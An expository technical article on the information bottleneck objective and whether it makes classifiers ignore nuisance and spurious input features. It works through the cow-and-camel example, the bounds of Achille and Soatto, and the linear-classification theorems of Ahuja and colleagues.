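# The information bottleneck as a way to make predictors ignore non-causal parts of their input

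## The objective and the kinds of input it is meant to discard

The information bottleneck (IB) is a method from information theory for summarising one variable, the input, while keeping its information about another, the target. Machine-learning researchers use it as a training penalty. A neural network computes an internal variable, here called the learned state, from its input and predicts the target from that state. The penalty grows with the amount of information the state keeps about the input. Researchers hope the network will then discard the parts of the input that have no causal bearing on the target, so that changing those parts does not change the prediction.

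The usual illustration is an image classifier for cows and camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach.

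Later papers sometimes report the cow-and-camel example as a real experiment. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) attributes a trained cow-and-camel network to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), but Beery and colleagues did not train one. They showed that a commercial image tagger recognised cows on pasture and missed them on a beach. They then measured the problem on photographs from camera traps, which are fixed, automatically triggered cameras that biologists use to monitor animals. Their classifier got 19% of images wrong at locations included in its training data and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the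 scenery around the animal is probably not the only cause. Lighting also differs between sites, and a crop still contains some background. Researchers continue to test on these photographs, most recently in *WildIng* (2026).

To train the network to stop using the background, one could add a bottleneck term to the loss, which would require a measure of how much information a state keeps about the input.

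### Information in bits

Suppose a collection of photographs is half cows and half camels, and Y is the label. The entropy of Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), is the average uncertainty about its value. Here H(Y) is one bit, and it would be zero if every photograph showed a cow.

Now let B be a bit that records whether the background is green or beige, and suppose that it matches the animal in 90% of the photographs. Knowing B reduces the uncertainty about the label from H(Y) to the conditional entropy H(Y|B), which is about 0.47 bits. This reduction is the mutual information, I(B;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|B), or about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric in its two variables, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

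Let S be another bit, the shape of the animal, and suppose that S determines the label Y. Once S is known, B gives no further information about Y. This is conditional independence, written Y ⊥ B | S or, equivalently, I(Y;B|S) = 0. B still carries 0.53 bits about Y when S is unknown.

The last tool is the data processing inequality. Because a network computes its state Z from the input X, perhaps with added noise, and has no separate access to Y, I(Z;Y) cannot exceed either I(X;Y) or I(Z;X). For example, if X is a perfect copy of a one-bit label Y, and Z is that copy with a 10% chance of a flip, the information about Y falls from one bit in X to 0.53 bits in Z. No later processing of Z alone can recover the lost information.

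### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from lossy compression. The standard theory gives the shortest code for a tolerated amount of distortion, but someone has to specify in advance which distortions matter, and nobody knows how to do that correctly for a signal such as speech. They proposed letting a second variable define what is relevant. For speech, this could be the transcript, whose entropy is orders of magnitude lower than that of the sound wave. If only the words matter, one can therefore compress a recording much further than its acoustic detail would suggest. In the notation used here, they minimise I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y) over all deterministic or random ways of computing Z from X, where β sets the weight on keeping information about Y relative to compressing X.

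Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace the information bottleneck problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) credits Tishby and colleagues with independently rediscovering and naming it. Machine learning researchers first used it for clustering. Much later, three groups working at the same time turned the objective into a loss for training neural networks.

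Authors put β in different places. Tishby and colleagues attach it to the relevance term, so that β = 0 sends every input to a single point and a very large β pushes towards arbitrarily fine detail. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, attach it to the compression term, and theirs is the form used from here on:

minimise H(Y|Z) + β I(Z;X).

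The two versions are equivalent because H(Y|Z) equals H(Y) − I(Z;Y) and training cannot change H(Y). A value of β in one version corresponds to 1/β in the other, so a large β now means heavy compression. At β = 1 or above, a constant state that ignores the input is optimal, because by the data processing inequality the penalty for keeping information about the target is at least as large as the resulting reduction in H(Y|Z).

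A state is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input has about the target, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if, among the sufficient states, it keeps the least information about the input. Suppose a photograph consists of two independent fair bits, the shape S, which determines the label, and M, which records whether the animal faces left or right. Four candidate states compare as follows.

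| Learned state | Uncertainty left about the label (bits) | Information kept about the input (bits) | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and M | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| S only | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| M only | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The state with both bits and the state with S alone are both sufficient, but only S alone is minimal. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) point out in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that minimising cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, amounts to setting β = 0, where all sufficient states score equally. When the input determines the label, any β strictly between 0 and 1 favours a state that holds only a copy of the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues consider this a defect, because varying β then fails to trace out the trade-off between compression and prediction, and a copy of the label is not an interesting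 summary of an image. It is much less of a problem when the only aim is to discard input.

With noisy labels, a positive β can also discard some information about the target, so Achille and Soatto obtain the minimal sufficient state in the limit as β goes to zero. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) describes the same ideal as the coarsest grouping of inputs that loses no information about the target. Exact minimal summaries of this kind exist only for special distributions, and the bottleneck gives approximate ones.

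Even those are hard to find. The hardness result in the title of *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) means that no efficient general algorithm is expected, and the paper's introduction lists only a few cases with an exact solution. Neural networks therefore train on a substitute for the objective.

Researchers also dispute whether the penalty is needed. *Opening the Black Box* argued that ordinary gradient training compresses the input without one, in a long second phase. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount, later experiments found that phase with activation functions that flatten out at both ends, such as tanh, but not with the common ReLU function, although the ReLU network predicted about as well. In a typical network without noise, I(Z;X) is either infinite or constant, and the apparent compression came from the way the experimenters had binned the activations.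 So we cannot count on ordinary training to make the cow classifier discard the background, and a penalty on I(Z;X) is meaningful only if the state is noisy or coarse enough for that quantity to vary.

### Three kinds of non-causal component

The facing direction in the table is an easy case because it is unrelated to the label, while the background is related to it. Separating the cases requires specifying what may change between training and use. The literature does this with environments, which are data distributions that the same causal system produces under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cows stand on green pasture and another where 90% do. An invariant feature, such as the animal's shape, keeps the same relation to the label in every environment considered. A spurious feature predicts the label in training through a relation that can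 change elsewhere.

**Nuisance.** In the diagram, arrows run from cause to effect, and N is the component to be discarded.

`N → X ← S → Y`

Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as a variable that affects the input and is independent of the target, I(Y;N) = 0. Facing direction qualifies, and so does lighting if it does not vary with the species. The definition is broad enough that, for any discrete target, they can write the input as a deterministic function of the target and some nuisance. Their proof that a minimal sufficient state ignores nuisances does not cover the green pasture, which carries 0.53 bits about the label. Readers could easily assume that it does, because people would ordinarily call the background a nuisance.

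**Spurious, with fully informative invariant features (FIIF).** Here the input contains both S and the background B.

`B ← S → Y`

Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features fully informative when, in every environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the target once those features are known. In their smallest example, the input has two bits, shape and background. The shape is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the label equals the shape, and the background matches the shape with a probability that is above one half but differs between environments. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) includes a larger synthetic version with cows, camels, grass and sand. The background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time in the three basic environments, and the background signal is a hundred times the size of the animal signal, so a linear model can use the background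 with far smaller weights.

Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets with human labels belong in this category, because the annotator looked at the animal and not at the grass. They make an exception for pictures so blurred that the annotator relied on the surroundings. This seems right for clear photographs, but it is an assumption about annotators that can't be verified from the images alone.

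**Spurious, with partially informative invariant features (PIIF).** The simplest case is a component that is an effect of the target.

`S → Y → B`

Now B still provides information about Y after S is known, in at least one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₂ helps predict Y even when X₁ is known, because X₂ contains the noise in Y. The best linear prediction from both inputs puts weight σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, which is about 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10 and about 0.95 with σ² = 20. The remaining weight, less than a tenth, goes to the cause X₁. If a new environment breaks the link from Y to X₂, the error has no upper limit.

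This structure can arise from a common cause as well as from an effect of the target. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) describe mice whose strain influences both their mutations and their body mass. Mutations that are frequent in the lighter, wild-derived strain predict low body mass whether or not they affect it. As they stress, the ordinary bottleneck is purely statistical, so it keeps this information too.

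What an information penalty can do depends on whether the invariant features are fully informative (FIIF) or partially informative (PIIF) about the label. A network can discard the background without losing training accuracy in the first case but not in the second. Nothing in the objective marks the background as the wrong thing to keep, because the objective depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y.

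"Invariant" also does not mean "causal". Ahuja and colleagues note that invariant features are causal in many of the examples in the literature but not in all. For example, the result of a medical test is an effect of the disease, but it is an invariant feature if the test's error rates and the disease's prevalence are the same in every hospital studied. The result would no longer be invariant if one more hospital had a different prevalence. A method that finds invariant features therefore isolates causes only if the environments differ enough that no non-causal feature is invariant across all of them.

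### Three ways the component can change

The word "ignore" is ambiguous too, because it depends on what someone does to the component.

The distribution of the component may shift. For example, cows may appear on beaches more often than they did in the training set, or a camera trap may be set up in a new valley. Each picture is still ordinary, but backgrounds and animals occur together at different rates. A shift can also introduce backgrounds outside the training support, the set of values with positive probability in training. The penalty is averaged over training inputs, so it does not directly constrain how the state represents a snowfield if no training picture contained snow.

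Random corruption, such as sensor noise, motion blur or poor light, alters the image independently of the classifier. Researchers usually measure robustness to it by average accuracy on the altered images.

An attacker, by contrast, picks the change that does the most damage within a stated limit, such as a maximum alteration per pixel. Researchers call accuracy under such changes robust accuracy. Mutual information is a poor guide to robust accuracy, again because it is an average. A state that records the facing direction in one photograph in a thousand, and leaves it blank in the others, keeps only about 0.012 bits more than a state that never records it. Random corruption will seldom produce such a photograph, but an attacker who can produce them at will can exploit the recorded direction every time.

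The claim that a bottleneck makes a predictor ignore the non-causal parts of its input means little unless we specify which component the predictor ignores, under which perturbation, and under what assumptions about how the data arose.

### Training on several environments

Two training methods serve as baselines for the bottleneck. The first, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is ordinary training, which pools the data from all environments and minimises the average loss. In the example with X₁ and X₂, ERM puts a large weight on X₂ because X₂ is the better predictor in both training environments.

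Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses labels that show which environment each example came from. It looks for a state on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment, and chooses the one with the lowest loss. A state that keeps only X₁ qualifies because the best coefficient on X₁ is 1 whatever the value of σ², whereas one that keeps X₂ does not, because its best coefficient changes with σ². A constant state also qualifies, but it predicts badly. The bottleneck is easier to apply because it needs no environment labels, but it therefore lacks the evidence that IRM relies on.

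When the invariant features are fully informative, a predictor that still uses the background can pass IRM's test, which led Ahuja and colleagues to add an information penalty to IRM. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) identify a computational obstacle as well in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* They construct problems in which exhaustive search recovers the single invariant direction from a moderate amount of data. If a certain sparse recovery problem is as hard as they assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can do the same.

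## Proofs for input components that are independent of the target

The bottleneck has its firmest theoretical support for nuisances such as facing direction, which are independent of the target. Achille and Soatto prove that a sufficient state can keep only a limited amount of information about any nuisance N:

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the state's information about the input minus the input's information about the target. A penalty on I(Z;X) lowers this limit for all nuisances at once, without requiring anyone to list or label them. The proof takes four lines, but its premises can fail in practice.

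### Splitting the input into target and nuisance

Achille and Soatto prove that any input X with a discrete target Y can be written as X = f(Y, N), where N is a nuisance. They draw N uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of Y. Then they arrange all possible inputs along a line and define f(y, N) as the point below which a fraction N of the inputs with target y fall. This is the usual way to turn a uniform random number into a draw from a chosen distribution, here p(x|y), so the constructed input and target have the same joint distribution as the real ones.

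This N is a random seed and need not correspond to anything a photographer could adjust. For example, the background bit matches the animal in 90% of the photographs. N can indicate whether the two match, which is independent of the label because matches are equally frequent for cows and camels. The background is then a function of Y and N, but it still predicts the label, so the split does not turn a spurious feature into a nuisance.

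Achille and Soatto reject defining a nuisance as a variable that adds no information about the target once the input is known, I(Y;N|X) = 0, because they consider this too weak. If the input determines the label, every variable satisfies the definition, including the animal's shape.

### The bound and its proof

Let N be any nuisance, and let the network compute Z from X, with any added noise independent of Y and N.

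1. Z depends on Y and N only through X, so the data processing inequality gives I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. The chain rule splits the left-hand side: I(Z;Y,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N). Therefore I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|N).
3. N and Y are independent, so H(Y|N) = H(Y) and I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N). Learning N as well as Z cannot increase the uncertainty about Y, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z) = I(Z;Y). Therefore I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y).
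4. Z is sufficient, so I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), which gives the bound.

The proof uses independence only in step 3, which would fail if N were a copy of the target, because I(Z;Y|N) would then be zero. It uses sufficiency only in step 4, so a state that has lost some information about the target still obeys the inequality at the end of step 3.

For the N constructed above, X is a function of Y and N, so step 1 holds with equality and

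I(Z;N) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y) − ε, where ε = I(Z;Y|N) − I(X;Y).

The residual ε is never negative, by steps 3 and 4. It is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, because I(Z;Y|N) cannot exceed H(Y). It is therefore zero when the input determines the label.

Achille and Soatto expect the residual to be negligible in most problems, but it can be large when labels are noisy. Suppose X is one fair bit and Y is a copy of it with a 10% chance of a flip. Let N record whether the flip happened. The state Z = X contains one bit of information about the input and 0.53 bits about the label, so the bound on its information about N is 0.47 bits. But Z contains no information about N, because X is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the label flipped. The residual is therefore the full 0.47 bits.

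They conclude that a sufficient state is "invariant (maximally insensitive)" to nuisances exactly when it is minimal. Invariant means I(Z;N) = 0, whereas maximally insensitive means only that no other sufficient state keeps less about N. A state can therefore be maximally insensitive without being invariant. For example, if half of the photographs are blurred, cows and camels equally often, and annotators label the blurred ones by tossing a coin, then blur is independent of the label. Every sufficient state must still record blur, because the right prediction is certain for a sharp photograph and fifty-fifty for a blurred one. The minimal sufficient state has three values: sharp cow, sharp camel and blurred. It keeps 1.5 bits about the input, of which half a bit concerns the label, and it fully determines whether the photograph is blurred.

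Later papers sometimes drop this qualification. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on neural codes for probabilities, cites Achille and Soatto for the claim that a minimal sufficient code is "necessarily invariant to all nuisance variation". The claim holds if the nuisance is independent of the whole predicted distribution p(y|x), which is close to the paper's own condition, but independence from the label alone is not enough.

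### A four-bit example

Suppose the input consists of four independent fair bits, where one is the target and the other three are the nuisance. Then I(X;Y) = 1 and the residual is zero, so the bound gives the exact amount of nuisance information in a sufficient state.

| Information kept about the input (bits) | Nuisance information in a sufficient state (bits) | A state that does this |
|---|---|---|
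| 4 | 3 | A copy of the input |
| 2 | 1 | The label and one nuisance bit |
| 1 | 0 | The label alone |

In the middle row, the remaining nuisance bit could be any of the three, or a combination of them, such as whether the first two agree. An engineer worried about one particular nuisance therefore cannot be sure it is gone until the total reaches one bit.

Sufficiency is essential here. Without it, a state could keep only one bit about the input, and that bit could be nuisance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, build a more general objection on cases like this. They divide I(Z;X) into information about the class and information about differences within the class, and they construct encoders with the same total but different within-class amounts. Because a penalty on I(Z;X) controls only the total, they add a second penalty on the within-class part.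 If the classes are the labels and the state is sufficient, the total fixes the split, since I(Z;X|Y) = I(Z;X) − I(X;Y), so the objection applies to states that have lost some information about the label.

Achille and Soatto extend the bound to a stack of layers, X → Z₁ → Z₂. A layer that pools several values or adds noise limits how much information passes from Z₁ to Z₂. Since I(Z₂;X) cannot exceed I(Z₁;Z₂), a sufficient Z₂ satisfies I(Z₂;N) ≤ I(Z₁;Z₂) − I(X;Y). In the four-bit example, if Z₁ copies the input and the connection to Z₂ can carry only two bits, a sufficient Z₂ holds at most one nuisance bit. With more layers, the last one keeps no more nuisance information than any earlier layer. But noise and pooling remove label information as readily as nuisance information, and Achille and Soatto point out that a sufficient last layer becomes harder to train as the stack grows. In networks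 with skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, the result applies between whole blocks but not necessarily between single layers.

### What a positive penalty weight does to sufficiency

Achille and Soatto obtain a sufficient invariant state from the objective in the limit as β goes to zero. With a larger β, the optimal state can lose a little information about the label if this removes enough information about the input.

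Tishby and colleagues derived a formula for the optimal state that shows how this happens. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. With β placed as it is here, the optimal encoder satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)) / β).

At the exact optimum, the distribution over states depends on the input only through its label probabilities p(y|x), so two photographs with the same label probabilities have the same distribution over states. A nuisance that leaves p(y|x) unchanged therefore has no effect on the state at any positive β, not only in the limit.

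Suppose the labels are noisy enough that every label has nonzero probability given any photograph. The divergences in the formula are then all finite, so every photograph has some chance of being assigned each value of Z in use. But a state is sufficient only if photographs with different label probabilities never share a value. Every positive β therefore loses some information about the target, unless the input is useless for predicting the label. The inequality from step 3 still limits the nuisance information, but minimising the objective no longer gives the sufficient state that the proposition assumes.

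How large β can safely be depends on the data. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) trained bottleneck networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset after flipping 20% of the training labels. When β was above about 0.31, the networks did no better than random guessing, although the digits are easy to tell apart. For two equally common classes and this flip rate, their theory guarantees that an informative state scores better than an uninformative one on the exact objective at any β below (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. Training with an approximate objective probably explains the small gap. With heavier label noise, learning could fail at any β above about 0.002. A network that fails in this way keeps no nuisance information, so a measurement of I(Z;N) is only meaningful alongside the accuracy.

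### When the input determines the label

A different difficulty arises when the input determines the label. Consider the curve that gives the most information a state can have about the label for each amount of information it has about the input. This curve rises with slope one until both quantities equal H(Y), and then it is flat. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that a state can reach any point on the rising part by copying the label with some probability and otherwise producing a fixed symbol.

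The bottleneck objective selects the points where the slope of the curve equals β. The slope is one on the rising part and zero on the flat part, so every β strictly between zero and one selects the corner where they meet, which is a copy of the label. At β = 1 all points on the rising part are equally good, and at β = 0 all points on the flat part are. Varying β therefore does not trace out the trade-off. When the input almost determines the labels, the optimal states all stay close to the corner, so nearly the same problem remains.

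At the corner, I(Z;X) = I(X;Y), so the bound is zero for every nuisance. Kolchinsky and colleagues say that the objective finds this point robustly, since the exact value of β makes no difference in theory. To reach the intermediate points, they replace I(Z;X) in the penalty with its square.

They tested both penalties on MNIST with a state of two noisy units, measuring information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Without a penalty, the state kept about 8 nats about the image. As soon as β was positive, this fell to about 2.3 nats, the entropy of ten equally common digits, while the training predictions stayed nearly perfect. By the bound, the most nuisance information the state could hold fell from about 5.7 nats to almost none. The network then collapsed to a constant state at β of about 0.45, well below the theoretical value of 1, which they attribute to practical details of the optimisation.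 With the squared penalty, the network merged more and more digits as β grew. In one run it put eight digits into a single cluster and left 1 and 7 on their own. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently, because once compression goes past the corner, different mergers of equally common classes score about the same on the objective.

### From leaked information to changed predictions

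A user of the classifier cares about predictions, and information in nats has to be translated into changes in them. Mutual information is an average of divergences: I(Z;N) is the average over nuisance values n of D(p(z|n) ‖ p(z)), which compares the states that occur with n to the states that occur overall. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts each divergence into a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

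TV ≤ √(D/2), with D in nats.

The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so averaging over n gives an average total variation of at most √(I(Z;N)/2). If the state keeps 0.02 nats about facing direction, this bound is √0.01 = 0.1. The probability that the classifier answers "cow" therefore differs from its overall value by at most ten percentage points, on average over facing directions. Because of the square root, lowering the bound to one percentage point requires cutting the leaked information a hundredfold, to 0.0002 nats.

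A rare nuisance value can have a divergence far above the average. Suppose that a classifier calls 13.5% of all photographs camels, but calls every photograph a camel when the lens is fogged, which happens 1% of the time. The divergence for fogged photographs is ln(1/0.135), or about 2 nats, but because they are rare they contribute only 0.02 nats to I(Z;N). The other photographs add less than 0.001 nats. For a divergence of 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in probability only to 1, which is true of any change in probability. Fog raises the probability of the answer "camel" by more than 86 percentage points.

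A value that never occurs in training has no weight in the average. In the four-bit example, suppose the third nuisance bit is always 0 in the training data. A state that copies the label when this bit is 0 and reverses it when the bit is 1 is minimal and sufficient on those data, but it is wrong whenever the bit is 1. Achille and Soatto do not explicitly assume that training and test data have the same distribution. They do assume sufficiency, and they acknowledge that it may be unattainable if the test distribution is very different.

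In *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019) report results that fit this limitation. They trained a classifier on MNIST digits at five rotations between −45 and 45 degrees, combining a bottleneck with a second state meant to hold everything not needed to predict the label. On those rotations, the classifier was 98.1% accurate, and the angle could be recovered from the predictive state only 20% of the time, which is chance for five angles. Accuracy fell to 87.3% at 55 degrees and 73.2% at 65 degrees. Part of the drop may come from steeply rotated digits being harder to read, but new angles clearly still affected the classifier, even though its predictive state held no recoverable information about the training angles.

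Even inside the training support, a state can carry zero information about a nuisance and still change when the nuisance changes. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), which applies the same ideas to control, describes the desired invariants as "uninformative, not constant". In the four-bit example, a state that records only whether the label and the first nuisance bit agree is independent of that nuisance bit, but flipping the bit in any input flips the state. This state is useless for prediction, but a sufficient state can behave in the same way. For example, a state that records the label and whether the first two nuisance bits agree is also independent of the first nuisance bit, but changes whenever that bit is flipped. A predictor that uses only the label from this state is unaffected, but a small I(Z;N) does not guarantee that the predictor will ignore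 the rest of the state.

### What the penalty adds to the ideal predictor

Suppose that the nuisance provides no further information about the label once the animal's shape S is known, so that p(y|s,n) = p(y|s). The ideal predictor p(y|x) then depends only on the shape. Ordinary cross-entropy training also targets p(y|x), so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it produces a predictor that ignores the nuisance even without the bottleneck penalty. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) explains that p(y|x) is a sufficient summary of the input and that every other sufficient summary determines it. All three states in the four-bit table support the same perfect predictor, and the penalty changes only what else the state contains.

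Any improvement in predictions on the training distribution is therefore possible only when learning is imperfect, most obviously because the sample is limited. Achille and Soatto hope that an invariant state will stop the classifier from overfitting to accidental associations between nuisances and labels, but the bound assumes I(Y;N) = 0, which rarely holds exactly in a finite sample. For example, if a training set has ten photographs, five of cows and five of camels, with a thousand irrelevant fair bits in each, then on average about one of those bits will match the label in all ten photographs by chance. A state that copies this bit has the same training loss as one that copies the animal's shape, and both keep one bit about the input, so the objective has the same value for both.

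The penalty does not prevent memorisation either. A network that memorises the ten labels can have a state that only copies the label, which is the optimum for clean labels. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that most training sets contain each input only once, so the label is a function of the input in the sample even where annotators would disagree. The favoured state then copies the recorded labels, including any mistakes. Achille and Soatto address memorisation by instead penalising the information that the network's weights hold about the training set. This information must grow in proportion to the number of examples for the network to memorise random labels.

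Zhang and colleagues report their clearest gains in classification with little training data. Their method uses two penalties and a specially arranged reference distribution, so the result does not isolate the effect of penalising I(Z;X). Jaiswal and colleagues accept that the exact optimum removes all nuisances, but consider the objective very difficult to optimise in practice because the encoder must first separate nuisances from predictive factors.

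The penalty may still be useful when the state itself matters, for instance because someone will train another predictor on it. Achille and Soatto trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of celebrity faces, using their penalty on the weights, and then trained a second network to reconstruct each photograph from the learned state. As the penalty increased, the reconstructions kept hair colour, sex and expression, but their backgrounds and hairstyles increasingly differed from those in the original photographs.

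## Proofs and counterexamples for input components that predict the target

Achille and Soatto's bound does not apply to green pasture, because pasture predicts cows in the training photographs. The ideal bottleneck state leaves out such a component only if the component adds no information about the target once the causal features are known. Otherwise every sufficient state must contain information about the component, and increasing β is a poor way to remove it.

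### A conditional-independence criterion

Suppose the input consists of causal features S, such as an animal's shape, and a spurious feature B, such as the background. A sufficient state keeps all the information the input has about the label, so two inputs with different label probabilities never share a value of it. Every sufficient state therefore determines p(y|x). Since p(y|x) is also sufficient, it is the minimal sufficient state, apart from renaming its values or adding noise unrelated to the input.

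This state ignores the background exactly when p(y|s,b) = p(y|s) for every combination of shape and background that occurs in training. This conditional independence, Y ⊥ B | S, is the condition for fully informative invariant features (FIIF). In the partially informative case (PIIF), p(y|s,b) varies with b, so a sufficient state must depend on the background.

The condition applies to what the input reveals about the shape, which may be less than the annotator knew. Suppose the true shape determines the label, but the photograph shows the right shape only 95% of the time, and the background independently matches the animal 90% of the time. An animal that looks like a cow in the photograph is then a cow with probability 0.99 on grass and 0.68 on sand. The ideal predictor therefore uses the background, although the background does not influence the label.

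As with nuisances, ideal training on cross-entropy alone leads to the same p(y|x), as long as every combination of shape and background occurs in training. So unless data are limited, the penalty can improve the predictions only when several predictors fit the training data equally well. This can happen, for example, because cows never appear on sand, or because many scoring rules give the same labels on every training photograph.

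### The two-bit example

In the two-bit example of Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals the shape. The encoder adds no noise, so the information a state keeps about the input equals the state's entropy. The comparison of possible states below assumes that the background matches the shape 90% of the time.

| Learned state | Information kept about the input (bits) | Error of the best prediction | IB objective | Objective at β = 0.1 |
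|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1.469 | 0% | 1.469β | 0.147 |
| Shape only | 1 | 0% | β | 0.100 |
| Background only | 1 | 10% | 0.469 + β | 0.569 |
| Constant | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.000 |

The shape alone has the lowest objective at every β between 0 and 1. Its objective is 0.469β lower than that of keeping both bits, and this difference comes entirely from the photographs in which the background does not match. With a match rate of 99%, the difference shrinks to 0.081β, or 0.008 bits at β = 0.1. An approximate training method could easily miss a difference this small.

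At a match rate of 100%, the background and the shape carry the same information. The first three states then each hold one bit and predict perfectly, so the objective equals β for all of them. Y ⊥ B | S still holds, but so does Y ⊥ S | B. The training set has no images where shape and background disagree, such as a cow on sand, so nothing in it favors the shape over the background.

At a 90% match rate, all four combinations of shape and background occur, but using the background can still cause errors. For example, a linear classifier that computes 2 × shape + background and predicts class 1 when the score exceeds 1.5 is right on all four combinations, so it stays right even if the match rate falls to zero. It can fail when the background takes a new value. With shape 0 and background 2, the score is 2, so it predicts class 1 instead of class 0. Any such classifier with a larger weight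 on the shape than on the background has zero training error, and Ahuja and colleagues point out that all of them also satisfy the invariant risk minimisation (IRM) condition, even if more environments are added. The bottleneck distinguishes them because the score takes four values if the background has any weight and only two if it has none.

### Theorems for linear classification

Ahuja and colleagues extend the example to many dimensions. The label shows which side of a hyperplane the causal features S lie on, except that it is flipped with a fixed probability q below one half, independently of S and B. The input is an invertible linear mixture of S and B. The distributions of S and B may change in a new environment, and a method succeeds if its error is at most q in every permitted environment.

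Their theorems combine three conditions. Features are *bounded* if their training values stay within a finite distance of the origin. The causal features are *strictly separable* if there is a gap between the hyperplane and the nearest training value. *Support overlap* means that every value in a new environment has occurred in some training environment. A theorem can require this of S, of B, or of their combinations.

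| Result | Assumptions about S | Assumptions about B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | Bounded, strictly separable | None | No deterministic algorithm can guarantee success |
| Theorem 3, first part | Bounded, strictly separable, support overlap | Bounded; support overlap for combinations of S and B | ERM and IRM succeed |
| Theorem 3, second part | Bounded, strictly separable, support overlap | Bounded in training; new environments can bring new values | ERM and IRM fail |
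| Theorem 4, FIIF part | Bounded, strictly separable, support overlap | In training, B = AS + W, where A is a fixed matrix and W is bounded, zero-mean noise; new environments can bring new values | The bottleneck succeeds, with or without IRM; ERM and IRM fail without it |

Theorem 2 concerns new animals and has little to do with backgrounds. If S has at least two dimensions, one can tilt the hyperplane slightly without changing any training label, because the training values are bounded and a gap separates the two classes. The tilted hyperplane could have produced the same data, so no algorithm can determine which of the two is right. A new environment can then consist entirely of animals that the two hyperplanes label differently. The other theorems exclude this by requiring support overlap for S. Linear regression does not need that condition, because a slope estimated on a short range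 of values also holds outside it.

In Theorem 3, the gap lets a classifier put a small weight on the background without mislabelling any training example. This weight does no harm if new environments contain only combinations of shape and background seen in training, but if the background can take any value, a large enough one overrides the shape. ERM and IRM "fail" in the sense that their sets of optimal solutions include such classifiers, though training does not necessarily find one.

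Neither part of Theorem 3 covers data that include every shape and every background but not every combination of the two. For example, if the background matches the shape in every photograph, a classifier that uses only the background has no training error.

#### Why the bottleneck succeeds in Theorem 4

In the version of the proof for discrete features, Ahuja and colleagues minimise the entropy of a linear score, a·S + b·B, whose sign gives the prediction. They require the average training error to be at most q.

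1. Substituting B = AS + W turns the score into (a + bA)·S + b·W.
2. For any given S, the score must have the correct sign whatever value W takes, or the training error would exceed q. Its average over W therefore has the correct sign too. Since W averages to zero, the first term alone classifies every training example correctly.
3. The two terms are independent. Adding a bounded, independent, non-constant term to another always increases entropy, so dropping b·W gives an equally accurate score with lower entropy.
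4. A score with any weight on B therefore cannot be optimal.

The proof uses both assumptions about W. If W were zero, B would be an exact linear function of S, step 3 would fail, and the bottleneck could not distinguish B from S, just as with a match rate of 100% in the two-bit example. If W depended on S, the entropy argument would not work as written. The theorem therefore does not cover the two-bit example, where W depends on S because a mismatch raises the background bit for one shape and lowers it for the other. The direct comparison still gives the same answer there.

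Ahuja and colleagues require the lowest possible error before minimising entropy, which rules out states that give up some accuracy for compression. This constraint corresponds to the limit of small β and requires knowing q. For continuous features, they add a little noise to the score because differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy, has no lower bound.

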